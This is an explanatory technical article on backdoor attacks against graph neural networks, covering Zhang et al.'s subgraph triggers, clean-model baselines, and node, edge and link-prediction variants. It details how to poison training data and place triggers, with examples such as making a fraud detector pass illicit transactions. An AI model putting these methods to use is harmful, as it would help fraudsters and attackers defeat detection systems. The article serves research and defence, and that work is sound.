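# Graph backdoor attacks beyond graph classification: nodes, edges and structural roles

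## How does a backdoor attack on whole-graph classification work?

In a graph backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with part of the training data for a machine-learning model that takes graphs as input. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger. The label that the model then gives is called the target class. A graph is a network of nodes, which may stand for people, payments or atoms, and edges that join pairs of nodes. Graph models help to detect fraud and malware and to design drugs, so some people have good reason to attack them. For example, a fraudster with a backdoor in a payment monitor could add the trigger to each new fraud so that the monitor labels it as legitimate.

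Backdoors came to graphs from image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first one to 2017 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In that attack, BadNets, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the false label to any image with the patch. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), first circulated in 2020, applied the idea to graph classification, in which a model gives one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule or the circle of contacts around one user. Other models label a single node, a single edge, or a node's role in the structure of its network. They compute much the same things as a graph classifier until the last step.

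### From node vectors to labels

Every node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The list may encode an atom's chemical element or facts from a user's profile. If a dataset has no node features, researchers can use each node's degree, the number of links it has, as Zhang and colleagues did in all their experiments.

A graph neural network (GNN) updates these vectors in rounds, or layers. In each round every node gathers the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own, a procedure called message passing. In the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), the update is

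$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $k$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. $\epsilon$ sets how much weight the node's own vector gets relative to its neighbours' vectors. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network whose weights are learned during training.

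The MLP's input is sensitive to changes in the links. If degree is the only feature, $\epsilon$ is zero, and $v$ has three neighbours with degrees 1, 2 and 5, the MLP receives 3 + (1 + 2 + 5) = 11 in the first round. Linking $v$ to another node of degree 4 raises the degree of $v$ to 4 and that of the new neighbour to 5, so the MLP receives 4 + (1 + 2 + 5 + 5) = 17, an increase of more than half. In the next round, the change also reaches the neighbours of $v$. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector reflects the features of all nodes within $k$ steps of it.

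Other GNNs replace the sum with a mean or a maximum. Xu, Hu and colleagues proved that this loses information. A sum can preserve the full count of neighbours of each kind, a mean preserves only the proportions, and a maximum preserves only which kinds occur. The mean over two identical neighbours is the same as the mean over ten, so a network that uses means may miss a trigger that consists only of rearranged links.

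Message passing produces one vector per node, whatever the task. The output layer then depends on what the model has to label. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a typical output layer for each of graphs, nodes and edges, which covers all the tasks in the table.

| Task | What receives the label | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Graph classification | A whole graph | $\mathrm{MLP}\big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\big)$: pool all node vectors, then classify |
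| Node classification | One node | $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}(h_i))$: classify the node's own vector |
| Structural role classification | One node, as a hub, a bridge and so on | The same as for node classification |
| Edge classification | A link that already exists | $\mathrm{MLP}([h_i \,\Vert\, h_j])$: join the vectors of both end nodes, then classify |
| Link prediction | A pair of nodes that may or may not have a link | $\sigma(h_i^{\top} h_j)$: turn the dot product of the two vectors into a probability |

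Whole-graph classification adds only a pooling step, or readout, to the computation used for node classification. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) describes node tasks as the same pipeline without the readout. For edges, *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of the attacks, adds that the classifier can also use features of the link itself, such as the amount of a payment. Structural role classification uses the same computation as other node classification and needs no output layer of its own. Its labels describe the part a node plays in the structure, wherever in the graph the node lies.

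Pooling helps an attacker because it combines the vectors of all nodes. A change anywhere in the graph can therefore affect the predicted label, so the attacker can put the trigger on any nodes.

### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

"Poisoning" covers any attack through the training data, and most kinds are not backdoors. NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, from targeted poisoning, which changes the answer for a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand. In both, the attacker's work ends when training starts. In test-time perturbation, which NIST calls evasion, the attacker leaves the training alone and alters an input to a finished model until the answer changes. A backdoor attack through poisoned data requires the attacker to act at both stages, since the same pattern has to appear in the training data and in the later input.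 According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires control of both.

An attacker who meets both requirements can use the same trigger on every graph and does not need to know the model's design. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with an earlier test-time attack on graph classifiers, which had to compute a different perturbation for each graph and had limited success when the attacker did not know the model.

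Yang and colleagues write the aim as two conditions on the trained model $f$. For a graph $G$ with true label $y$, trigger $\Delta$ and target class $y_t$, the attacker wants

$$f(G + \Delta) = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad f(G) = y.$$

Each condition has its own measure, and the attack success rate measures the first. The tester inserts the trigger into every test graph whose true label is not the target class, then calculates the share that the backdoored model puts in the target class. The tester excludes graphs that truly belong to the target class because classifying them correctly would look like a successful attack.

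Clean accuracy, a model's accuracy on test graphs without the trigger, measures the second condition. The tester compares the clean accuracy of the backdoored model with that of a model trained on untouched data, and the difference is the accuracy lost to the attack. A buyer who tried the model on a few trusted examples would notice a large loss and might never deploy the model. (Zhang and colleagues reserve "clean accuracy" for the untouched model and call the backdoored model's accuracy on the same graphs "backdoor accuracy".) Both measures remain in use. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025), which describes an attack on graph classifiers, reports an attack success rate and a "clean accuracy drop" in the same sense.

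The first measure counts every triggered graph that the model assigns to the target class, whatever the reason. It can therefore overstate the backdoor's effect, because a model that makes many mistakes will assign some of these graphs to that class even without a backdoor.

### The attack, step by step

Zhang and colleagues use a small subgraph as the trigger. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger size $t$, in nodes, and a density $\rho$, which is the share of the $t(t-1)/2$ possible links that exist. The default is an Erdős–Rényi graph: each pair of nodes receives a link with probability $\rho$, independently of all other pairs. If no link comes up, the attacker draws again.
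2. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training graphs. This fraction is the poisoning budget.
3. In each of these graphs the attacker selects $t$ nodes at random, matches them at random to the nodes of the trigger, and overwrites the links among them with the trigger's links. Links from these nodes to the rest of the graph stay as they were. If a graph has fewer than $t$ nodes, the trigger replaces it entirely.
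4. The attacker changes the label of each poisoned graph to the target class.
5. The victim trains a GNN on the mixture in the usual way. The poisoned graphs have the trigger in common and all carry the target label, so the model comes to associate one with the other.
6. Later the attacker takes a graph that the model should put in some other class, overwrites the links among $t$ of its nodes with the same trigger, and submits it.

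In the threat model, a company collects training graphs from its users, some of whom work for the attacker. Those users must control the labels as well as the graphs, which is a strong assumption if the company does its own labelling.

The random draw in the first step is a compromise between making the trigger easy to learn and making it hard to detect. A complete subgraph, in which every node links to every other, would be easy to learn, but a defender could search the data for complete subgraphs, and large ones hardly ever occur naturally in many datasets. According to *BadImplant* (2026), almost all backdoor attacks on graph classification still overwrite a subgraph with the trigger, although some train a second network to generate a different trigger for each graph.

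The researchers tested the attack on three datasets. In Bitcoin, each graph shows one transaction together with the transactions that exchanged money with it, and the label is "illicit" or "licit". In Twitter, each graph shows a user with followers and followed accounts, and the label is "fake" or "genuine". COLLAB contains co-author networks of physicists, labeled by three subfields. The Bitcoin and Twitter tasks are really about classifying a single transaction or user, and the researchers turned them into graph classification by extracting the network around each one as a separate graph. The target class was "licit" in Bitcoin and "genuine" in Twitter, so a successful attack makes the model classify an illicit transaction as licit or a fake user as genuine.

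By default, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs, using a trigger with a density of 0.8 and 20% as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, rounded up. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from these settings.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 658 | 1,481 | 5,000 |
| Classes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Average density | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
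| Trigger size in nodes | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Poisoned training graphs (about) | 22 | 49 | 166 |

The Bitcoin trigger has only three nodes, so it can hold at most three links. At density 0.8, a random draw gives a triangle about half the time and usually a chain of two links otherwise. Replacing the links among three random nodes of an average Bitcoin graph changes about two links. Triangles and chains must also be common in the clean graphs, so this trigger can hardly be the distinctive pattern that the authors say a trigger should be.

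### Success rates and the clean-model baseline

With these settings, Zhang and colleagues reached attack success rates of 0.78 on Bitcoin, 0.82 on Twitter and 0.75 on COLLAB. Clean accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.70 on Bitcoin, from 0.71 to 0.69 on Twitter and from 0.78 to 0.75 on COLLAB. The success rate rose with trigger size, trigger density and the share of poisoned graphs. On Twitter, it reached 0.90 when the trigger was 30% of the average graph size. The choice of model made little difference on Twitter, where the success rate was 0.81 with SAGPool and 0.84 with HGP-SL, two other GNNs.

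Taken alone, these figures give the misleading impression that poisoning 5% of the data lets the attacker move about 80% of graphs into the target class. The paper corrects this by comparing how often graphs from outside the target class were assigned to it under four conditions: with the trigger in neither the training nor the test graphs, in the training graphs only, in the test graphs only, and in both.

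| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both (the full attack) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The third row gives the clean-model baseline to compare with the fourth row. It shows how often a model that was never poisoned predicts the target class when the input contains the trigger. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, this happens for about half of the graphs, so an attacker could get that far by scrambling a few links at test time, without poisoning the model.

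The poisoning accounts only for the margin over the baseline, which is 27 points on Bitcoin, 58 on Twitter and 23 on COLLAB. The datasets also rank differently by this margin. Their raw success rates are nearly the same, but the margin on Twitter is more than twice that on either of the others. The Bitcoin figures come from only 110 test graphs, so 0.51 and 0.78 correspond to about 56 and 86 graphs. That difference is too large to be chance, but a difference of a few points on this dataset would mean little.

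Zhang and colleagues explain that the baseline is so high because the trigger damages the graph, so the clean model makes more mistakes, and with two classes every mistake on a non-target graph counts as a success for the attacker. COLLAB has three classes, but the target class was the largest, with 1,589 of the 3,321 training graphs, and the model tended to predict it when uncertain.

A similar bias seems to explain the gap between the two fraud datasets. The clean Bitcoin model classified 40% of unmodified illicit transactions as licit. Given its overall accuracy of 0.73, it must have correctly classified about 86% of the licit ones, so it was already biased towards the attacker's target class. The clean Twitter model had the opposite bias. It correctly classified 81% of fake users but only about 61% of genuine ones, and inserting the trigger made it reclassify few fake users as genuine.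 The baseline therefore depends on the target class. The experiments used only one target class per dataset, and the other might have given quite different results. In the 2025 clean-label attack, for instance, the target class makes up 400 of the 2,000 graphs in one molecule dataset, so a model's ordinary mistakes would probably help the attacker less there.

The second row of the table shows how detectable the backdoor is when no trigger is present. On Twitter, the backdoored model classified 28% of fake users as genuine, against 19% for the clean model, an increase of almost half. Overall accuracy fell by only two points, because the share of genuine users that the model recognised rose from about 61% to about 66%, which offset roughly half of the loss. To see the increase in missed fakes, a defender would have to check the errors for each class and have a clean model for comparison.

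Image classifiers rarely pose this problem. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes an attack on them that changes only the training labels. In the control, with no labels changed, two networks with clean accuracies of 94% and 93% assigned the target class to 0.3% and 0.0% of the images with the trigger. With 1,500 labels changed, the rates were 82% and 70%, so the poisoning caused practically all of the effect. These networks were accurate to begin with, whereas the graph classifiers of Zhang and colleagues were wrong on more than a fifth of their clean inputs.

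Even for images, a low baseline applies only to the trigger measured. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports finding patterns that work as triggers in models that were never poisoned, for many known types of backdoor. Random triggers like those Zhang and colleagues drew are unlikely to exploit such a weakness. An attacker who optimises the trigger against a model may well find one, and a high success rate would then be even weaker evidence that the poisoning had worked.

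Few papers make it easy to compare an attack's success rate with a clean-model baseline. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) repeated the random attack with the same trigger density, relative trigger size and poisoning budget on two other datasets, Mutagenicity (molecules) and facebook_ct1 (activity networks from Facebook). The success rates were 98% and 100% against GIN, and 80% and 64% against GraphSAGE, another common GNN. The paper gives no clean-model baseline. This hardly matters at 98% or 100%, unless the trigger alone makes a clean model fail, which is possible. The 64% is much harder to interpret, because both datasets have two classes, and if the baseline were as high as on Bitcoin, the poisoning would account for 13 points.

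### What the model recognises in the trigger

One experiment suggests what the model learns from a trigger. Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for every poisoned graph and every test graph on Twitter, keeping only the size and density fixed. The attack success rate was 0.81, compared with 0.82 when they used a single trigger throughout, so the exact arrangement of edges seems not to matter. They suspect that the random triggers are similar enough for the model to treat them as one pattern. Since degree is the only feature, the model is plausibly responding to a group of nodes with unusually many edges among them.

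The density tests fit that reading. The researchers deleted random links from the Twitter graphs to produce average densities from 0.1 to 0.5, then attacked them with a trigger of density 0.3. Attack success tended to fall as the graphs grew denser, but it also had a local minimum at 0.3, where the graphs' average density matched the trigger's and the trigger differed least from any other small group of nodes.

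This may also be why Xu, Xue and Picek got such high rates with the same settings. Calculated from its numbers of nodes and links, the average graph in their two datasets has a density of only 0.06 or 0.07, compared with about 0.5 in Twitter and COLLAB, so a trigger with a density of 0.8 stands out sharply. A chemist would notice it too, since each atom in the trigger would have four or five bonds within the trigger alone. The weaker results on GraphSAGE fit this explanation. Xu, Xue and Picek attribute them to GIN's greater power to represent graphs, and a network that does not sum over neighbours is indeed less able to detect that a node has gained some.

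Zhang and colleagues also found that, at a density of 0.4, random Erdős–Rényi triggers had a higher success rate than triggers generated by two standard methods for producing realistic networks. The small-world method links each node in a ring to its nearest neighbours, then moves some of the links at random. Preferential attachment adds nodes one at a time and links each mostly to nodes that already have many links, which produces hubs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that triggers made with these two methods look too much like parts of real graphs, so it is harder for the model to associate them with the target class.

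That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes. On Bitcoin the triggers have three nodes, too few to form a meaningful hub or small world. On Twitter the formula for preferential attachment yields 36 links among 13 nodes, a density of 0.46 instead of the intended 0.4. This is closer to the density of the Twitter graphs, and the trigger may have done worse for that reason alone. In the small-world triggers, each link was moved with a probability of 0.8, which leaves little of the original ring.

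The trigger's placement had a large effect on the attack's success on Twitter but little effect on Bitcoin and COLLAB. By default, the attack overwrites the links among randomly chosen nodes. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the nodes with the most links, the success rate on Twitter fell from 0.82 to 0.68. It fell to 0.55 with the least-linked nodes and to 0.28 with the most tightly connected group, only slightly above the baseline of 0.24 for random placement. A dense trigger changes very little when it overwrites an already dense group, which would explain the 0.28 rate. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, all four methods had success rates between 0.74 and 0.83.

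Xu, Xue and Picek used GNNExplainer, which estimates how much each node contributes to a model's prediction, to place the trigger on either the most important or the least important nodes. Against GIN, the least important nodes worked about as well as random ones, with attack success rates of 98% on Mutagenicity and 100% on facebook_ct1. The most important nodes gave 94% and 95%. They argue that overwriting the important part of a graph blurs the difference between the classes, so the model must use capacity to tell them apart that it could have used to learn the trigger. The parts of a graph that a defender has least reason to inspect are therefore also good places for the trigger.

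If the model responds to dense subgraphs, a defender might search for them. Zhang and colleagues tested this alongside a smoothing defence that guarantees some predictions against small triggers. They ran a dense-subgraph detector on the triggered graphs and gave it the trigger's size. It found the trigger in 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of Twitter and 2% of COLLAB. Twitter and COLLAB graphs are dense enough to contain many groups of nodes that look just as suspicious. Deleting whatever the detector found left the attack success rate at 0.71, 0.77 and 0.74 respectively, and cut clean accuracy to 0.53, 0.58 and 0.59. On Bitcoin, where the two classes are equally common in the test set, 0.53 is close to chance, and a model that guesses would put about half of the triggered graphs in the target class even without a backdoor.

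## What changes for the attacker when the target is part of a larger graph?

In the Bitcoin and Twitter experiments, Zhang and colleagues turned questions about single nodes into graph classification by treating each node's ego network (the network around it) as a separate graph.

Treating each Twitter user's ego network as a separate graph hides the fact that one account can belong to many ego networks. If two users share a follower, that follower appears in the data as two unrelated nodes, and the attacker can rewire one without affecting the other. On Twitter itself, the follower is a single account, so changing its links could alter both ego networks at once.

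The separate graphs also make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The default Twitter trigger covers 13 randomly chosen nodes out of about 63, so in roughly four graphs out of five it leaves out the user whose label matters, and the attacker has to rewire that user's contacts. In an average graph, a trigger of density 0.8 adds about 30 links among the 13 accounts and removes about 8, but a fake user cannot make strangers unfollow one another. In the Bitcoin data the links are flows of money, and nobody can delete a payment already recorded on the blockchain.

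*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) keeps a network of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions as a single graph and has the model label each node, which represents one transaction. This is closer to the problem a fraud team faces, and it changes what a trigger does.

### How a trigger reaches bystanders

When training graphs are separate, altering one can affect the prediction for another only through the model's learned weights. Nodes in a single graph also affect each other directly, through message passing. In a GNN with $K$ layers, a trigger can change the vector of every node within $K$ hops, including nodes the attacker is not targeting.

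Suppose the attacker attaches one new node to an existing node, the host. The new node's features reach the host after one GNN layer, the host's neighbours after two, and their neighbours after three. OGB-arxiv, a citation network often used in these experiments, has 169,343 papers with about 14 links each, so a two-layer GNN would carry the trigger to an average host and about 14 untargeted neighbours.

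Xi and colleagues treat the bystanders as targets. Their attacker replaces a subgraph $g$ of the graph $G$ with a trigger, which gives a new graph $G'$, and trains the model $f_\theta$ with two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{v \in N_K(g)}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(v; G'),\, y_t\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{v \notin N_K(g)}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(v; G'),\, f_{\theta_0}(v; G)\big)$$

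$N_K(g)$ is the set of nodes within $K$ hops of $g$. The loss on the left is small when the model puts all of these nodes in the target class $y_t$, and the loss on the right is small when its predictions for nodes farther away match those of the original model $f_{\theta_0}$. The researchers also measure the drop in accuracy only on the nodes farther away, so this figure leaves out the misclassified neighbours. An attacker who wanted to change a single label would see those neighbours as unwanted damage that might give the attack away.

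A false label can also harm a node's neighbours. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that this effect may noticeably lower the model's accuracy when the node has many links. Their method for choosing which nodes to poison therefore penalises high degree. Much of the mislabelled node's vector comes from its neighbours' features, so the model learns to associate those features with the wrong class, even though the label itself does not travel along the links.

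Triggers on neighbouring nodes can also distort the measured success of an attack. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied graphs with several types of node, such as papers and authors. They attached triggers to one test node at a time, then to increasing shares of the test nodes, up to all of them. As the share grew, the success rate rose in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that neighbouring triggers sometimes reinforce and sometimes disturb one another, and they recommend testing one node at a time. Testing with all the triggers in place measures an attack on every test node at once, which few attackers would attempt.

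### How much of the trigger is left after averaging

Whether a node's label changes depends partly on how much of its vector comes from the trigger. Take a GNN that averages a node's features $x_v$ with those of its $d$ neighbours. Attaching one trigger node with features $x_\tau$ changes the first-layer average from $\bar{x}_v$ to

$$\bar{x}'_v = \frac{d+1}{d+2}\,\bar{x}_v + \frac{1}{d+2}\,x_\tau$$

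The trigger supplies $1/(d+2)$ of the average for a host with $d$ neighbours, which is 20% for a host with 3 neighbours and 1% for a host with 98. To reach 20% at the larger host, the attacker would have to link 25 trigger nodes directly to it. Adding nodes behind the first one does not help in this round, because only direct neighbours enter the average.

If we ignore the learned weights, the same arithmetic gives the trigger's share of each vector after a second round. For the host with 3 neighbours, the share is now 14%, partly because the trigger node sends its features again. For a neighbour of that host with 3 links, it is 5%. With the 98-neighbour host, the shares are 0.5% for the host and 0.25% for a neighbour with 3 links.

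The dilution is weaker in some networks. GIN adds up its neighbours' features, so the trigger node contributes its full vector at any host, although this makes a smaller relative difference to a large sum. The widely used graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each neighbour by one over the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, counting a link from each node to itself. At the host with 98 neighbours, a trigger node with a single link gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, while the host's own features get only 0.01. A newly created account with one link can therefore count for more than the host's own profile, though the other 98 neighbours still supply most of the total.

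Hubs do not pose this problem for an attacker who targets whole graphs. With mean pooling, $t$ trigger nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes contribute $t/n$ of the pooled vector, however many links each has. Zhang and colleagues set the trigger's size in proportion to the average graph size, so its share was 20% to 26% on their three datasets.

A trigger can succeed even when it makes up a small share of the graph. *BadImplant* reports a success rate of at least 99% for each of three target classes on graphs made from CIFAR-10 photographs, using a trigger with only 2% as many nodes as the average graph. The trigger nodes had random features, and a model can learn to give a large weight to a rare feature. The dilution figures therefore measure the strength of the signal before learning, and cannot predict the success rate by themselves.

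### One endpoint or both

When the target is an edge, the attacker can attach the trigger to either endpoint or both. In edge classification, the classifier takes the two concatenated endpoint vectors as input, so a trigger at one endpoint changes half of that input. Because the edge already exists, one more round of message passing carries the trigger's features across it to the other endpoint.

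Link prediction usually concerns two unlinked nodes, which may be far apart. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Link-Backdoor* that triggers for whole graphs therefore do not transfer to this task, since a trigger in the wrong place has no effect on the pair. Their trigger always includes both nodes in the pair, along with newly injected nodes.

The output layer gives another reason to include both. Write the endpoint vectors as $z_a = u_a + s_a\tau$ and $z_b = u_b + s_b\tau$, where $\tau$ is the trigger's contribution and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are its shares. A model that scores the link by the dot product then computes

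$$z_a^\top z_b = u_a^\top u_b + s_b\,u_a^\top \tau + s_a\,\tau^\top u_b + s_a s_b \lVert \tau \rVert^2$$

The last term appears only if the trigger touches both endpoints, and because it is always positive, it raises the score of any pair. With a trigger at $a$ alone, the only change is $s_a\,\tau^\top u_b$, which can raise or lower the score depending on $b$. Dilution applies twice to the last term. Its coefficient is 0.04 if both endpoints have 3 neighbours and 0.002 if one has 3 and the other has 98.

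The number of bystanders grows faster when the targets are pairs of nodes than when they are single nodes. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (Sun, Dai and Wu, 2024) uses a single new node as the trigger and joins it to both endpoints of every poisoned pair. Its 1% poisoning rate on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, gives 27 poisoned pairs. If the pairs do not overlap, the trigger node gains 54 neighbours. These form 1,431 pairs connected through the trigger, of which the attacker relabelled only 27. When the attacker later joins the same node to two more papers, the model may predict links from each of them to many of the 54, as well as the intended link between the two. The published success rates cover only the intended pairs.

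### Overwriting links or attaching nodes

Zhang and colleagues overwrite the links among existing nodes, and Xi and colleagues replace an existing subgraph. An attacker who supplies a whole graph can choose all its links, but in a large network most links belong to other people. Dai and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to change existing nodes' links or features. Their attacker creates new nodes and links them to existing ones, for example by linking fake accounts to a user on a social network. Sun and colleagues agree that attackers rarely have the access needed to edit existing nodes and links. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), a paper on defences, also assumes that the attacker attaches subgraphs, first to nodes in the training graph and later in the same way to nodes in an unseen test graph.

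Attaching a trigger to the target can require someone else's cooperation. A fake account can follow anyone on a platform with one-way links, but a friendship needs the other side's consent. An attacker who targets their own account doesn't need anyone else's consent. Chen and colleagues let their attacker do only what an ordinary user can at test time: open accounts, edit their profiles and make links. That is enough for a fraudster to get their own account classified as legitimate. To get someone else's account frozen as fraudulent, the attacker must get a link to an account they do not control.

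*BadImplant* compares overwriting with attaching, though on whole graphs and with three triggers at once, each with its own target class. On graphs made from MNIST's handwritten digits, the clean model's accuracy was 90.6%. Overwriting reduced this to 18.1%, while attaching left it at 90.5%. The three triggers' success rates were 2.5%, 21.9% and 78.1% with overwriting, and all were above 99.8% with attaching. A single link between the trigger and the graph was enough, and using up to five made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

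The contrast is striking, but it is weaker evidence about attacks with a single trigger. The three overwriting rates on MNIST add up to about 103%. They could add up to at most 100% if the model could not tell the triggers apart, because it would then divide the triggered graphs among the classes in the same way each time. The attack thus seems to have failed largely because the model confused the triggers. On CIFAR-10, overwriting worked almost as well as attaching, and Zhang and colleagues lost only two or three points of accuracy with one overwritten trigger. For nodes in a large network, the better argument for attaching a trigger is that an attacker can do it in practice.

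Even a well-placed trigger may stop working when the features of nodes around the target change. Chen and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to the features of test nodes and their neighbours, leaving the links unchanged. On a network of academic papers, all but one of the attacks that tailor the trigger to the target's surroundings lost much of their success. Attacks with fixed triggers lost little in most cases. An attacker targeting a graph classifier can avoid this problem by submitting a finished graph that nobody else edits.

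### Ways into the training data

The standard attack also needs false labels, and one way to introduce them is through user reports. Dai and colleagues point out that social networks collect many labels for malicious accounts this way, so an attacker can file false reports. Because a report normally accuses an account, this method suits an attacker who wants innocent users flagged better than one who wants fake users to pass as genuine.

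Someone who publishes a dataset has more freedom. Chen and colleagues assume a malicious data provider who contributes part or all of the training graph and could overwrite links in it as easily as attach nodes. Attackers do not need to see all the training data. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) assumes access to only a small part of it, whereas Dai and colleagues give their attacker the training data but no knowledge of the model's design.

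The attacker can also tamper with a model instead of a dataset. Xi and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the weights of a pre-trained GNN and offers it for reuse. The victim adds a classifier and trains the system further on clean data, so the attack requires no false labels in the victim's dataset. For node classification, though, Xi and colleagues assume that the attacker has both the graph and the classifier, far more than they assume for classifying whole graphs.

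With all these routes, the attacker must still produce the trigger at test time. *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with a traffic-control system. The attacker adds fake pulses of traffic to the training data (eight evenly spaced clusters of vehicles every two minutes) and changes the road's label from congested to free-flowing. To use the backdoor, the attacker must reproduce the pulses with forged messages from vehicles or compromised roadside sensors.

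### Whether the attacker sees the test nodes

In a transductive setting, the test nodes are already in the training graph, without labels, so an attacker who has that graph can read their features and links and design a trigger for a particular target. In an inductive setting, the test nodes arrive after training. Dai and colleagues give the example of new users on TikTok. Their attacker designs triggers on the unlabelled nodes of the training graph and relies on those triggers working on new nodes. To test this, the researchers withhold 20% of the nodes, attack half of these and measure clean accuracy on the other half.

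The transductive attacker knows more than the inductive one but depends on when the operator runs the model. The attacker adds the trigger to the test node after training, so it has no effect unless the operator runs the model again on the changed graph. In the inductive case, the operator has to run the model anyway to label new nodes.

The terms "inductive" and "transductive" can mislead, because Xi and colleagues call their graph-classification experiments inductive and their node-classification experiments transductive. Graph classifiers normally label graphs that were absent from training, but node classification can be either inductive or transductive. Sun and colleagues' link-prediction attack is transductive.

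### The four tasks compared

Budgets are hard to compare across tasks because researchers count different things. On Cora, Dai and colleagues poison 10 nodes. Each trigger has up to three new nodes, three links among them and one link to the poisoned node. Chen and colleagues count added nodes plus added links, so they would count up to 70 additions for the same attack. Ten nodes are 0.4% of the graph's nodes, but only a tenth of the nodes have labels, so ten is about 4% of the number of labeled nodes.

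The entries below for graphs, nodes and link prediction follow published attacks. Those for edge classification and structural roles are inferences from them.

| | Graph | Node | Edge | Structural role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Links inside some training graphs, or nodes added to them | Nodes attached to hosts, or links among existing nodes | Nodes attached to one or both endpoints | Links around the host, through new or existing nodes |
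| What the attacker relabels | The whole graph | The host | Link prediction: an absent link, recorded as present. Edge classification: the label of an existing edge | The host's role, which the trigger may really have changed |
| What the attacker must control at test time | One graph, often the attacker's own | At least one link to the target, and usually some new nodes | Link prediction: links to both endpoints. Edge classification: links to at least one | Enough links around the target to form the trigger |
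| How the budget is counted | Share of training graphs | Number of poisoned nodes, or added nodes plus added links | Link prediction: poisoned pairs divided by the number of nodes. Edge classification: share of labelled edges | Number of poisoned nodes |
| Who else is affected | No other graph directly | Other nodes within $K$ hops of the trigger | Other pairs with an endpoint within $K$ hops | Other nodes within $K$ hops, some of whose true roles may change |

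## Do subgraph triggers carry over to node classification?

Xi and colleagues provided the first direct test by running the same attack on both whole graphs and single nodes. In their graph trojaning attack (GTA), the attacker changes the model's weights but not its architecture. GTA replaces the random trigger of Zhang and colleagues with triggers designed by a second neural network, the trigger generator, which makes a different one for each place where the attacker wants a trigger.

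### How GTA makes a trigger

The generator starts from a small subgraph $g$ that the trigger will replace. A graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, turns every node $i$ of $g$ into a vector $z_i$ that reflects the node's features and surroundings. From these vectors the generator computes the trigger's links $\tilde A$ and features $\tilde X$:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ if } \cos(W_c z_i,\, W_c z_j) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ else } 0, \qquad \tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

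The generator links two trigger nodes if their vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ are similar enough after transformation by $W_c$, and it computes each node's new features from $z_i$ using $W_f$ and $b_f$. It learns all three parameters. Since $z_i$ depends on the node's surroundings, one generator produces different triggers in different places.

In graph classification, the attacker also has to decide where to put the trigger. GTA searches for the subgraph that needs the fewest link changes to become the trigger. In node classification, the attacker picks the subgraph $g$ beforehand, so this search is unnecessary.

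Training the generator requires a backdoored model, and backdooring the model requires triggers. Xi and colleagues write this as a two-level optimisation over the trigger $g_t$ and the model weights $\theta$:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t),\, g_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,\, g_t)$$

The loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when the attack succeeds, and $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is small when the altered model behaves like the original on clean inputs. An exact solution would require retraining the model after every change to the trigger. GTA instead alternates between a training step on the model and a step on the generator, and it evaluates the trigger on the model as it would be after one more training step.

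For graph classification, Xi and colleagues assume that the victim will add a classifier the attacker has never seen. Their losses therefore compare the GNN's output vectors, and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ pulls the vectors of triggered graphs towards those of clean graphs in the target class. For node classification, the attacker has the complete classifier, so both losses use predicted labels instead, as in the formulas given earlier.

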